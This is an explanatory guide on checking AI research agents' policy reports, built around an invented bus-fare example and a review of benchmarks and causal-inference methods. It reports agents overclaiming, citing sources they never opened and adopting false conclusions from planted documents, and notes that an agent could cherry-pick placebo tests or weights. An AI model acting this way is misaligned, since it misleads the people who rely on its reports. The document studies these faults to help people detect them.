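GPT-5 then scores each conclusion from 1 to 5, based on the smallest correction that would make it faithful to the evidence. The examples here are invented and all concern the claim "cheap fares raise employment".

| Score | Repair needed | What the cited studies might show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Gains in almost every city |
| 2 | Add a caveat | Gains everywhere except one small town |
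| 3 | Change something material, such as the scope or certainty | Gains only where buses reach areas with vacancies |
| 4 | Recast the conclusion as much narrower or mixed | Gains in about half the cities and none in the rest |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion | More bus journeys, with no data on employment |

The researchers tested seven systems on four sets of research questions. The ranges below show each system's lowest and highest results across the four sets.

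| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% | 3–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| QUEST (open source) | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| DR Tulu (open source) | 59–69% | 7–13% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

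Even with the best systems, roughly a quarter of the main conclusions needed a material change. With Gemini Deep Research, nearly all did, and the change needed was often severe. The choice of agent matters, but a commissioner can't rely on that choice alone. These rates may not hold for policy reports, since more than half the questions were about AI research. SmoothScore also compares a conclusion only with the documents the agent cited, so a conclusion can score 1 and still be false if those documents are wrong.

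The wording of the question affected the answers. When people asked which of two approaches was more promising, agents tended to pick a winner and drop the qualifications. A commissioner who asks which policy did most for employment may get the same kind of answer. Agents also overclaimed by stating a result from one setting as a general rule, or by using phrases such as "definitively proves".

One likely cause is that agents cite pages they haven't read. On one set of questions, Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited. For the rest, it relied on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. Sonnet 5 opened 2%. A study's limitations are usually in the body of the paper, so an agent that reads only snippets won't see them.

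Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both agents the full text of the documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence. The share of Luna's conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12%, and Sonnet 5's fell from 61% to 25%. Providing only the documents or only the instructions had a much smaller effect. Asking for both takes a commissioner little effort, and the log should show whether the agent opened its sources.

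### Why correct citations are not enough

Suppose 20 studies have examined fare cuts, of which 8 found a gain in employment and 12 found none. An agent reads 5 of them, 4 of which found gains, and concludes that most studies find gains. It describes and cites all 5 correctly, so a checker who opens every citation will find no error even though the conclusion is false.

This can happen without any intent to mislead. If the first study an agent reads reports a gain, the agent may search next with similar terms, find similar studies, and stop before it finds different ones. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measured the effect on 200 questions from medical reviews. They scored each of 3,169 studies from −1 to 1 for the direction and strength of its evidence. Two language models then searched the same studies in different orders. The average score of the studies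 they read differed by 0.24 depending on whether supporting or opposing studies came first.

They also propose a correction. A statistical model predicts the score of every study in the pool, including those the agent never opened. The studies that the agent did read show how far off the predictions are. With N studies in the pool and a limit of K search rounds, the basic estimate is

average predicted score + (1/K) × sum over studies read of (actual score − predicted score) / (N × chance of choosing that study × chance of reaching that round).

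Dividing by the chances gives more weight to studies that the agent was unlikely to read, since each represents many that it missed. The estimate is noisy after a short search, so the researchers move it part of the way towards the average prediction. Compared with averaging the studies read, this cut the influence of document order by 39% on the medical questions, but the error by only 9%. On 216 runs of a publicly available agent, it cut the influence of order by 87% and the error by 60%.

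Few commissioners could use this method, because it needs a fixed pool of documents and a record of the agent's selection probabilities. A rougher check is to ask for every search result the agent saw, randomly pick ten that it didn't read, and see whether they support the same conclusion as the ones it did. This won't help if the searches were one-sided, so the checker should also run one search for studies that found no effect.

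*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) points out two further gaps in citation checks. These checks skip sentences without a citation, which often contain the agent's own synthesis, and they can't detect that a cited source is outdated or disputed. When experts checked important or risky claims from AI-written research reports against the wider literature, they found that 27% were unsupported. The rate for an average sentence is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately chose riskier claims.

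### False conclusions from credible pages

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote convincing documents in support of false conclusions and added them to the material that agents could search. They tested two open-source agents, each with three language models, on 100 research tasks. With one false document added, agents adopted its conclusion in 54.7% of reports on average. Without the document, no reports adopted the conclusion, which is unsurprising because an agent is unlikely to arrive at such a specific falsehood by itself.

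Agents given three false documents adopted their conclusion in 61% of reports when the documents looked like research papers and 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. The documents' position in the search results hardly affected the rate. The rate was 40.5% when the documents arrived before the research began and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. A late source deserves extra suspicion because the agent has no time left to find contradicting evidence.

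The models could recognise these falsehoods when asked to check a document, but often accepted them when writing a report. The researchers kept only documents that five models with search tools had all judged misleading, and three of those five also ran the agents. Telling the agents to verify evidence and adding a second agent to check the finished report reduced the problem unevenly. In one agent, adoption of the falsehoods fell from 60–76% to 15–62%, depending on the model.

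*DRNoise* (2026) presents a test closer to the work of a policy analyst. An agent can work out the answer to each of its 100 questions from ordinary records, such as ledgers and delivery logs. The researchers then added one plausible summary with a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points for the four models that had done well without the summary. GPT-5.4 found at least one truthful record every time, but it usually accepted the summary and made fewer searches, 4.5 on average instead of 7.1.

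A general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Instructions that distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to as much as 67, although the researchers wrote them with this trap in mind. When the researchers gave the model all the records along with the false summary, it scored 91. GPT-5.4 could therefore do the reasoning, but it stopped looking for evidence once it had an answer.

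Both experiments used planted documents, so they don't measure how often agents find such pages on the open web. But policy research is full of press releases and consultants' summaries, many of them written for organizations with a stake in the outcome. If the bus-fare agent took its 2 points from the transport authority's announcement, the checker should ask for the employment records and recalculate the figure. The same goes for any other number the conclusion depends on.

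### Agreement with expert reviews in health

Researchers can test an agent's whole conclusions in medicine, because experts have already written careful answers to thousands of questions. Cochrane, an international research network, publishes systematic reviews, which gather the studies on a question and assess their quality. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called SciConBench from more than 9,000 of these reviews. They tested agents on 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended, and blocked access to the reviews themselves.

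A model splits both the agent's conclusion and the experts' conclusion into single facts, rewriting each so that it makes sense alone. Doctors judged about 96% of the extracted facts to be faithful to the original. *Factual precision* is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share it contradicts. For example, if the review supports six of an agent's ten facts and contradicts one, precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. *Factual recall* is the share of the experts' facts that the agent covers. The overall score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low.

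The best system in the main test, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337. A much newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.411. When o3-deep-research had access to the reviews, it scored 0.508, so part of that score came from finding the experts' answer.

These scores somewhat understate the agents' performance. An agent loses precision when it makes a true statement that the review doesn't mention, and the researchers didn't test how a doctor with a web browser would do. The contradictions are more worrying. Between 45% and 84% of conclusions contained at least one claim that the review contradicted, depending on the system and whether it could see the reviews. Some agents reversed the direction of a treatment's effect.

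Jung and colleagues also read 20 logs to see what went wrong. In 18, the agent mishandled evidence it had found, for example by overstating the certainty of "very uncertain" findings or giving effect sizes that were in none of its sources. Only six had problems with finding or choosing sources. The sample is small, but it suggests that a longer list of references won't fix most of these errors. For the bus-fare report, the checker should look up each cited effect size in its source and confirm the number and its sign.

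### How far to trust the judges

Two SmoothScore researchers scored 73 conclusions by hand and gave the same score 58% of the time. GPT-5 matched the first researcher about as often (56%) and was within one point on 93% of conclusions. But when GPT-5 gave a conclusion 3 or more (higher is worse), the first researcher did too only 62% of the time, so many of the problems it flags are debatable.

Other AI judges did worse, mostly because they scored more harshly. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the researcher's exact score 27% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 19%. All three judges ranked three systems in the same order as the researcher but exaggerated the differences between them. The researcher's average scores were 1.96 for Luna and 2.71 for Gemini Deep Research, while GPT-5's were 1.71 and 3.04. The real gap between the best and worst systems is therefore probably smaller than SmoothScore suggests,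 though still large.

Joshi and colleagues had the same difficulty with their 186 claims. Seven models given identical instructions found overclaiming in 34% to 66% of them. The models agreed more about what a method could establish than about what the wording implied. An AI judge is therefore useful for choosing which claims a person should read first, or for comparing two reports if it scores both. Whether a report passed a rule such as "reject any report with more than 20% overclaiming" would depend mostly on the choice of judge.

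Human experts can make many mistakes when they check claims. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in AI-written reports on questions from their own fields, and hid test claims with known answers among them. The experts judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Roughly four in five test claims contained a planted error, so most of the wrong judgments were probably cases where an expert missed one.

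The same experts then reviewed verdicts from AI verifiers, with the evidence for each, and changed their own answers when the evidence was better. After three rounds their accuracy was 90.9%. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the same claims repeatedly, and the verifiers also improved from round to round. The experts didn't simply defer to the verifiers, since they rejected a wrong AI verdict in 13.3% of cases and were misled by one in 2.8%.

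Huang and colleagues' verifier, using GPT-4.1, was right about 83% of claims, compared with 58.5% for the best of the older tools that rely on search snippets. It cost $1.16 per claim, so a commissioner can afford to check every important claim in a policy report. A sensible approach is for the expert to judge each claim before seeing the verifier's verdict and evidence, then spend the remaining time on claims where the two disagree.

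### The opposite fault

An agent can avoid overclaiming by hedging everything. "Fare cuts may affect employment in some circumstances" would probably get the best possible SmoothScore, because almost no evidence could contradict it, but it would be useless to a council. SciConBench's recall measure detects this fault better, since an answer that makes no definite claims covers few of the experts' conclusions.

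A report can be better calibrated without becoming vague. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave agents full documents and instructions on calibration, the reports contained only slightly fewer conclusions, and the researchers observed that the main message often stayed the same. In a separate test, agents revised their reports using the evidence that the support and skeptic agents had found. Their scores on questions written by experts rose by 4.4 points for Luna and 12 for Sonnet 5, but the reports became two to three times as long.

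The checker should therefore ask whether the evidence supports only a weaker version of each claim, and whether it supports a stronger one. A good hedge includes a number or a condition. In the bus-fare report, "may have affected employment" would leave out most of what the agent found. A fair version would be: "Over twelve months, employment among low-income residents rose by about 2 points more than in the comparison city (95% interval 0.4 to 3.6), and the gap first appeared in month three. This is the effect of the fare cut only if the two cities would otherwise have changed by the same amount. We did not measure how far people looked for work."

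## Checking whether confounders could explain the effect

In the invented bus-fare report, the agent rules out local growth because employment in one comparison city stayed flat. That supports the 2-point estimate only if nothing else made the two cities diverge that year. The checker therefore has to look for other causes and work out how large each would have to be to explain the estimate.

### Naming the comparison

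The checker should be able to state in one sentence what the report uses to estimate what would have happened without the supposed cause. For the bus-fare study, that sentence would state the parallel trends assumption. If the report doesn't give enough information to write this sentence, the checker should send the report back to the agent.

Agents' reports will usually use difference-in-differences to address confounders. In *AI One-Shot Papers*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) examined 592 papers from APE, the Zurich project that mass-produces policy evaluations. By their own description, 64.2% of the papers used difference-in-differences or an event study, which tracks the gap between treated and untreated groups period by period. Another 20% used regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as an income limit for a benefit. Nearly 74% of the APE papers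 mentioned difference-in-differences at least three times, compared with about 35% of working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), most of which presumably had human authors.

Agents favour this design because it needs only a policy date and public figures for two groups, and the code nearly always returns a number. Goldsmith-Pinkham worries that the design looks mechanical but takes a lot of judgement to do well.

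An agent might choose a neighbouring city as the comparison because the two cities share a regional economy. Cheap buses might then let residents of the first city take jobs that residents of the second would otherwise have had. If the cities are the same size, and employment rises by 1 point in the first and falls by 1 point in the second, the estimated effect is 2 points even though the two cities together have gained no jobs.

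Studies of many cities can also go wrong by using a city that has already cut fares as a comparison. Say city A cut its fares last year, and the effect on employment grows from 1 point last year to 3 this year. City B cuts its fares this year and gains 1 point. An analysis that uses A as the comparison for B subtracts A's 2-point increase from B's 1-point gain and gets −1, so the fare cuts seem to reduce employment even though they raised it in both cities. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains that the conventional regression makes such "forbidden comparisons" whenever places adopt a policy at different times. Newer methods avoid this by using as comparisons only places that haven't yet adopted the policy or never do. An agent trained on decades of older papers could easily write the conventional regression, so the checker should look for it in the code.

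### Listing rival causes

Possible confounders are things that changed in only one city, or that affected one city more than the other. Council minutes, local newspapers and residents are good sources for finding them.

| Rival cause (invented) | Does the comparison city remove it? | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Regional boom | Only if both cities gain equally | Which industries grew, and how many people each city employs in them |
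| New warehouse near the bus depot | No | Opening date and number of low-income residents hired |
| Job-training scheme launched with the fare cut | No | Start date and number of places |
| New method of counting employment | Only if both cities adopted it together | Notes published with the statistics |

The checker can often limit how much of the effect a rival explanation could account for without more statistics. If the city has 20,000 low-income residents, 2 percentage points is 400 jobs. A warehouse that hired 250 of them could directly account for at most 1.25 points. It might account for much less, since some of those 250 would have found work elsewhere and others may have reached the warehouse only because the bus was cheap.

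A regional boom is harder to limit this way because there is no payroll to count, but a second comparison city can help. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* describes a method that uses one comparison group more sensitive to the economy than the treated group and another less sensitive. The method assumes that, without the treatment, the treated group would have changed by an amount between the two. If employment rose by 1 point in a more sensitive city and fell by 0.5 in a less sensitive one, the fare cut's effect would be between 1 and 2.5 points, before allowing for sampling error. That range is less precise than "2 points", but it depends on a weaker assumption.

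### Choosing what to control for

Controlling for a variable means comparing only people or places that are alike in that respect. The analysis should control for anything that could influence both the policy and the change in employment, using measurements taken before the policy began. The bus-fare plan lists age, education and last occupation. All three could matter if the two cities' residents differ in these respects and the job market shifts in favour of, say, younger workers.

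Adjusting for some variables makes the estimate worse. One kind is a mediator, such as the distance people travel to look for work, which the plan already leaves out. A less obvious kind is a *collider*, a variable that two others both affect. Bus-pass ownership is a collider because cheap fares and having a job both make people more likely to buy a pass.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 residents have jobs both before and after the fare cut, so the policy has no effect on employment. Before the cut, 100 people with jobs and 20 without hold a bus pass. Cheaper passes then attract more people, and afterward 150 people with jobs and 100 without hold one. Employment among pass holders has fallen from 83% to 60%. An agent that looked only at pass holders, because it thought they were the people the policy affected, would wrongly report a large loss of jobs.

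The same rule applies to the warehouse. Counting the people who work there, as above, is safer than dropping them to remove the warehouse's influence, because the fare cut may have affected who took those jobs.

Past employment is a more difficult case. If a city cuts fares because employment has just fallen, controlling for past employment may remove a confounder. But *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* cites work showing that matching on past outcomes can also create bias. Suppose employment in the comparison city is normally 45%, and the agent chooses that city because it happened to match the first city's 50% in the month before the cut. Employment there will probably fall back towards 45%, which will make the fare cut look successful even if it did nothing. An agent should match cities on how employment changed over several years rather than on its level in a single month.

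### Testing where there should be no effect

A *negative control* is a group or outcome that a confounder would affect but the policy could not. For the bus-fare study, the checker might use higher-income residents whose households had a car for every adult before the cut. If their employment rose 1.5 points more than that of similar people in the comparison city, the fare cut would be an unlikely reason, and local growth would be a better one. If growth helped both income groups equally, the fare cut could explain only 0.5 of the original 2 points.

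The checker can also test outcomes that cheaper bus tickets should hardly change but that would probably rise in a local boom, such as freight traffic and business electricity use. Another check is a *placebo test*, in which the checker gives the policy a false date, such as two years before the city cut fares, and uses only data from before the real cut. The estimated effect should be near zero.

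Researchers can also repeat the analysis with a different treatment. *The association of herpes zoster and influenza vaccinations* examined whether British patients vaccinated against shingles were less likely to develop dementia. People who accept vaccines may differ from others in ways that also affect dementia, so the researchers ran the same analysis with flu vaccination instead. A similar association with the flu vaccine would suggest that such differences explain at least part of the result. The comparison would be harder to interpret if flu vaccination also affected the risk of dementia.

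A negative control is reassuring only if its estimate is precise. An estimate of 0.3 points with a standard error of 1.5 is "not significant", but it is compatible with a rise of 3 points, which is larger than the effect being checked. The plan should also list the placebo tests in advance, so that the agent can't report only the ones that passed.

### Looking at trends before the policy

The most common check on difference-in-differences is whether the two groups moved in parallel before the policy. An agent can chart this in seconds, but parallel lines are much weaker evidence than a reader is likely to think.

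If employment in the fare-cutting city was already rising steadily relative to the other city's, and the fare cut did nothing, the drift in the year before the cut would be the same size as the false effect in the year after it. If the estimate for each year has a standard error of 0.8 points, a significance test on the earlier year would miss a drift of nearly 1.6 points a year about half the time. A drift of that size would explain most of the 2-point result.

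In *Pre-test with Caution*, Roth (2022) examined how much this matters in practice. He found 70 papers with event-study charts in three leading economics journals, and 12 of them had the data and other features he needed. None of the 12 reported how large an earlier trend its data could rule out. Roth simulated steady trends that each paper's test would detect half the time. In the worst case, the bias was larger than the published effect, and intervals that should contain the true effect 95% of the time did so 24% of the time. Journals may favour papers whose tests find no earlier trend, so the problem could be smaller in research generally.

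Passing the test can make the bias worse, as it did in most of the cases Roth simulated. This is because the estimates before and after the policy usually share a baseline, such as the month before the fare cut. If employment happened to be unusually low that month, an earlier upward trend is harder to see, and the later rise looks larger.

The test still has some value. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) simulated a policy with no effect in groups that were already drifting apart. With one fairly strong drift, 71.7% of all analyses found a false effect, compared with 24.9% of those that passed the test. The lower rate is still about five times the nominal 5%.

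The usual test assumes that trends are parallel unless the data show otherwise. A better one, called an *equivalence test*, assumes that the difference in trends is large and passes only if the data show that it is small. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) applied such tests to a 2004 study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky and cast doubt on its results, because differences in trend too small for the usual tests to detect could have produced them. For the bus-fare study, the commissioner would have to decide in advance what counts as small, perhaps 0.5 points a year.

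Even perfectly parallel trends before a policy can't rule out the effect of something else that happens at the same time as the policy or after it. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* repeats a joke example in which boys and girls grow at the same rate until about age 13 and then diverge, which doesn't show that bar mitzvahs make boys taller. Roth's more serious examples are two reforms that start together and a recession that begins after the policy and hits one group harder. The new warehouse is a problem of this kind, because employment in the two cities could have moved together for ten years before it opened.

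Economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth therefore ask how far trends could have diverged after the policy, given how far they diverged before it. In one version of their method, the analyst assumes that

divergence after the policy ≤ M × largest divergence before it,

and then finds the value of M at which the conclusion fails. Suppose that the largest earlier difference between the cities, over any twelve months, was 0.5 points. An M of 4 would be needed to bring the 2-point estimate to zero. But its 95% interval already starts at 0.4, so an M of about 0.8 would be enough for the interval to include zero. The finding could therefore lose its statistical significance even if the cities diverged less than they had before. The full method also allows for error in measuring the earlier divergence, which would tend to widen the interval further.

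M depends on which earlier years the agent includes. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) extends the method to let analysts give some earlier periods more weight than others. This makes sense if, for example, one of them was a pandemic year, but an agent could also use the weights to play down a year that weakens its conclusion, so the weights should be in the plan.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

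Sensitivity analysis can also deal with confounders that nobody has measured. The *E-value* is the minimum strength of association that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome, beyond the measured controls, to explain away a result. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula, which uses the risk ratio RR (the probability of the outcome with the treatment, divided by the probability without it):

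E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

In the bus-fare case, the risk ratio is 52/50 = 1.04, so the E-value is 1.04 + √(1.04 × 0.04), or about 1.24. The lowest possible E-value is 1, which means that no confounding is needed to explain the result. The checker should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. In this case, that end is a gain of 0.4 points, which gives a risk ratio of 1.008 and an E-value of about 1.10. A weak confounder could therefore explain the result, and a very weak one could make it statistically insignificant.

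A good study can have a low E-value. A large randomised trial that found the same small effect would also score 1.24, although random assignment would make a confounder much less likely. The E-value measures how strong a confounder would need to be to explain the effect, so the checker still has to judge whether one that strong is plausible.

For a study of two cities, 1.24 is actually too reassuring. The E-value assumes that the confounder is equally strongly associated with the treatment and the outcome. More generally, if those two risk ratios are *a* and *b*, the confounder can produce an apparent risk ratio of at most

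*a* × *b* / (*a* + *b* − 1).

The new warehouse exists in one city and not in the other, so *a* has no upper limit and the expression approaches *b*. The warehouse would need to raise employment by only 4%, from 50% to 52%, to explain the whole effect. This is obvious without the formula, but an agent that reports "E-value 1.24" may lead the reader to think that a confounder would have to raise employment from 50% to 62%.

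The *robustness value* does a similar job for regressions. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, define it as the minimum strength of association that hidden confounding would need, with both the treatment and the outcome, to change the conclusion. They measure strength as the share of the remaining variation that the confounder explains, after the controls have explained what they can. To bring an estimate to zero, the robustness value is

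RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = |estimate / standard error| / √(degrees of freedom).

The degrees of freedom are roughly the number of independent observations minus the number of quantities the regression estimates. Suppose the agent had studied residents of many cities and got the same estimate of 2 points, with a standard error of 0.8 and 2,500 degrees of freedom. Then f = 2.5/50 = 0.05, and the robustness value is about 4.9%. A confounder that explained 4.9% of the remaining variation in both fare cuts and employment could account for the whole effect. One that explained about 1.1% of each could make the estimate statistically insignificant.

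Few people know whether 4.9% is a lot, so it helps to compare it with the strength of a measured variable. Suppose education explains 3% of the remaining variation in employment and 0.5% of the variation in fare cuts. By Cinelli and Hazlett's method, a hidden confounder as strong as education could account for about 0.5 of the 2 points. The checker can then ask whether local growth is likely to matter more than education, which a labour economist could at least discuss.

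An agent can do these calculations quickly because software such as *sensemakr* runs on standard regression results. The checker should look at which measure the agent chose. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) warns that some earlier methods can give the wrong answer about robustness when the controls are correlated with the missing variable, as they often are.

### How well agents do this

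*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tests identification separately from estimation. It contains 174 questions with real datasets from political science papers and textbooks. For each question, GPT-5.3 had to describe the full research design, including the estimand and controls, and then calculate the effect. It chose the right kind of design 81.0% of the time but got every part right only 37.9%.

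| Design | Questions | Right kind of design | Every part right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 94.0% | 59.7% |
| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 95.5% | 11.4% |
| Instrumental variable | 22 | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Adjustment for measured variables | 40 | 40.0% | 30.0% |

(An instrumental variable affects the treatment, and affects the outcome only through it.)

The overall figure understates how well the model did. In 28 of the regression discontinuity questions, it gave the estimand the wrong technical label. Another 24 errors came from questions about one home-visiting programme, which the model mistook for a randomised trial. The 59.7% for difference-in-differences is a better guide to how the model handles the kind of study agents usually write, though about two in five of those designs still contained an error.

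The model often chose the wrong controls, leaving out necessary ones in 42 cases and including harmful ones in 10, so a checker should expect missing controls more often than harmful ones. Yet 83.3% of its estimates fell within the 95% interval of the reference answer, so an estimate close to what experts would get is weak evidence that the agent's design was sound. Sawarni and colleagues accept only one design per question, so they may have marked some defensible alternatives as errors.

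Agents have more trouble when they must design a study without a dataset. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 744 published policy studies, and its main results cover 74 papers from 2025. Models read about a policy and its setting, then proposed a way to measure the policy's effect. The best single model, GPT-5.1, scored 0.578 out of 1 overall and 0.493 on choosing the type of design. Using GPT-5.1 in a team of agents with separate roles raised the overall score to 0.665. With several of the other models, the team chose worse controls than the model alone, perhaps because the team had to produce code that ran and so preferred simple designs. These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

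*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested newer models, including on questions where the right answer is to abstain. It used artificial datasets generated from known causal diagrams, each with a story describing it. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability, which nobody has measured, affects both irrigation and erosion. The agent has to decide whether the data can reveal the effect before it estimates anything.

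All 12 agents could read the causal structure from the stories. Their most common reasoning error was to claim that the data could identify an effect when it couldn't, usually because the story contained an instrument. With some further assumptions, the instrument in the irrigation story, a subsidy, can identify the effect of irrigating on farmers who irrigate because of the subsidy, but the question was about the average effect on everyone.

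GPT-6 Astra did best on the more realistic of two exams, passing 96.1% of the questions that had a single right answer or required abstention. GPT-5.5 passed 81.0%, and the weakest model passed 59.2%. Some models that answered nearly all the answerable questions correctly still abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. The agents' 95% intervals contained the true effect too rarely, mostly because they were too narrow. A commissioner should therefore ask directly whether the data can answer the question, and be suspicious of narrow intervals.

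Astra's result is impressive, but the stories mention every important variable, including the unmeasured ones. An agent studying a real city has no such story to work from, so it may reason perfectly about the confounders it has thought of and still miss others, such as the warehouse.

AI systems can also audit a finished study's assumptions. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents one called ARGUS for difference-in-differences studies. It searches a study for evidence on eleven points, such as parallel trends, spillovers and other policies introduced at the same time. The researchers planted eleven flaws, one at a time, in a short made-up study. ARGUS, using GPT-4o, found 73% of them, while a keyword search found 18%.

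ARGUS did less well on real papers. Across 26 economics papers, it abstained on about 40% of its assessments because it couldn't find relevant evidence. In five papers that two people had also assessed, 25 of its 33 completed judgements were too severe and none were too lenient. Often it had found the wrong passage and concluded that the evidence was missing. None of the 26 papers evaluated climate policy, the subject in the title, so its performance on that subject is unknown. For the bus-fare report, a tool like this could help a checker decide where to look, but its "high risk" labels shouldn't count as findings.

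The most encouraging results come from Netflix's oci-agent, which follows a fixed procedure described in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026). A person writes the analysis plan, including the possible confounders. The agent then runs a standard notebook with tested statistical tools, and a critic (the same system in a different role) reviews the diagnostics.

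Chou and colleagues, who built the agent, tested it on a classic problem from the economist Robert LaLonde. A randomised experiment had found that a job-training programme raised annual earnings by $1,794. The test replaces the experiment's control group with people from one of two general surveys, who were very different from the trainees. In a simple comparison, training then appears to have *reduced* earnings by $8,498 with one survey and $15,205 with the other. The agent has to recover the experimental result by adjusting for the differences between the groups. The researchers disguised the data so that the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, couldn't recite the famous answer.

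The agent's median error was 19% with the easier survey and 52% with the harder one. When the same model wrote its own analysis code, its errors were often larger than the true effect, even when the researchers told it which statistical method to use. With the harder survey, the critic certified only one of the 20 results, because too few people in the survey resembled the trainees. An estimate with a 52% error would be a serious problem if it reached a decision maker as a finding, but much less of one if it came with a clear warning that the comparison was poor.

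The procedure seems to help a lot, and a commissioner could reasonably require something similar. But the critic can only judge whether the groups are alike in measured characteristics. It would have no reason to reject the bus-fare study if whoever wrote the plan hadn't heard about the warehouse. Before the agent runs its final analysis, the commissioner should show the list of rival causes to a few people who know the local job market and ask what is missing.

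## Checking the timing and the lag

If the fare cut still seems to have had an effect after the search for confounders, the checker can examine the agent's claim that the effect took three months to begin. A council copying the policy would want to know when to expect results and when to give up. The checker can also use the lag to test the explanation, as long as the agent predicted it in advance.

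The bus-fare plan predicted that employment would begin to rise two to six months after the cut. If a chance rise was equally likely to begin in any of the first twelve months, it would fall in that five-month window 5 times in 12. A correct prediction therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the explanation by at most 12/5, or 2.4. Correctly predicting month three alone could have multiplied them by up to 12. If the agent chose the lag after seeing the data, the match doesn't change the odds.

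### Searching through many lags

Suppose the fare cut did nothing, and the agent tests for an effect in each of the next 24 months at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71.

Monthly employment estimates are rarely independent, partly because they all use the same baseline month. If the baseline is as noisy as each of the other months and the noise is otherwise independent, the chance falls to about 46%. But false positives then tend to come in groups, and a reader may mistake a group for a lasting effect.

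The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of lags the agent tried. With 24 lags, the threshold drops to about 0.2%. The 2-point estimate has a standard error of 0.8 and a p-value of about 1.2%, so it passes the 5% threshold that applies if the plan specified month twelve, but fails the corrected one that applies if the agent picked month twelve out of 24.

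Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary when estimates are correlated. A *simultaneous confidence band* accounts for the correlation. *The role of parallel trends in event study settings* (2020) explains that a 95% band should contain the whole curve of effects 95% of the time, while an ordinary 95% interval should contain the effect for a single month that often. An ordinary interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, and a band for 24 months extends between 1.96 and about 3.07, depending on the correlation. The agent should also count any lags it tried and left out of the chart.

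### Estimating the effect month by month

An event study measures each month's gap between the two cities relative to the gap in a baseline month, usually the last month before the policy. The bus-fare chart therefore shows an effect of 2 points at month twelve.

A *distributed-lag model* relates this month's employment to this month's fare change and to the changes in earlier months:

employment = a + b₀ × fare change now + b₁ × fare change last month + b₂ × fare change two months ago + … + error.

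Each b is the extra effect that arrives after its delay, and adding the b's up to a given delay gives the total effect by then. The model is useful when fares have changed several times by different amounts. If it stops at six monthly lags, it can't show an effect that takes nine months to appear.

*Local projections* use a separate regression for each delay. To estimate the effect after h months, the agent runs

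employment h months later = aₕ + bₕ × fare change now + controls + error.

*Local Projection Inference is Simpler and More Robust Than You Think* (Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) shows that confidence intervals from local projections remain reliable at long delays if the controls include past values of the variables. With one fare cut and one comparison city, all three methods depend on the same comparison, so their agreement wouldn't be independent confirmation.

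The right interval depends on the claim. *Inference for Local Projections* (Inoue, Jordà and Kuersteiner, 2023) distinguishes between judging one estimate, following the response over a period, and asking whether there was any response at all. An ordinary interval suits a claim such as "2 points at month twelve", if the plan named that month. A claim that "the effect grew steadily from month three" needs a band covering all the months involved.

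The shape of the curve can mislead when a study covers several cities. Suppose fares have been low for two years in city A, where the effect is always 3 points, and for one year in city B, where it is always 1 point. The average effect is 2 points in the first year and 3 in the second, because only city A has data for the second year. The effect seems to grow even though it is constant in each city. *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods* (2024) suggests charting each group of adopters separately, or using only places with data for every month shown.

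The same paper warns that some methods calculate the estimates before a policy differently from those after it. An agent might chart month-to-month changes before the fare cut and total changes after it. If the cities were drifting apart by 0.1 points a month throughout, every early estimate would be only 0.1 and look harmless, while the later ones would climb to 1.2 by month twelve. The chart would then appear to show an effect that began with the fare cut.

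### When the effect starts before the policy

If employment in the fare-cutting city began to pull ahead before the cut, people may have anticipated the policy, for example by accepting distant jobs once the council announced cheaper buses. Rising employment may instead have brought in the revenue that paid for the cut, which would be reverse causation. Or a confounder, such as a regional boom, may already have been raising employment before the cut.

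Sun and Shapiro write in *Linear Panel Event Studies* that researchers can't separate anticipation from a failure of parallel trends. That is true of the chart alone, but dates can help. Nobody can anticipate a policy before hearing of it, so the checker should find out when the council first discussed the cut in public. If employment was already pulling ahead by then, anticipation can't explain how the rise began. Council papers may also show whether strong tax receipts prompted the decision.

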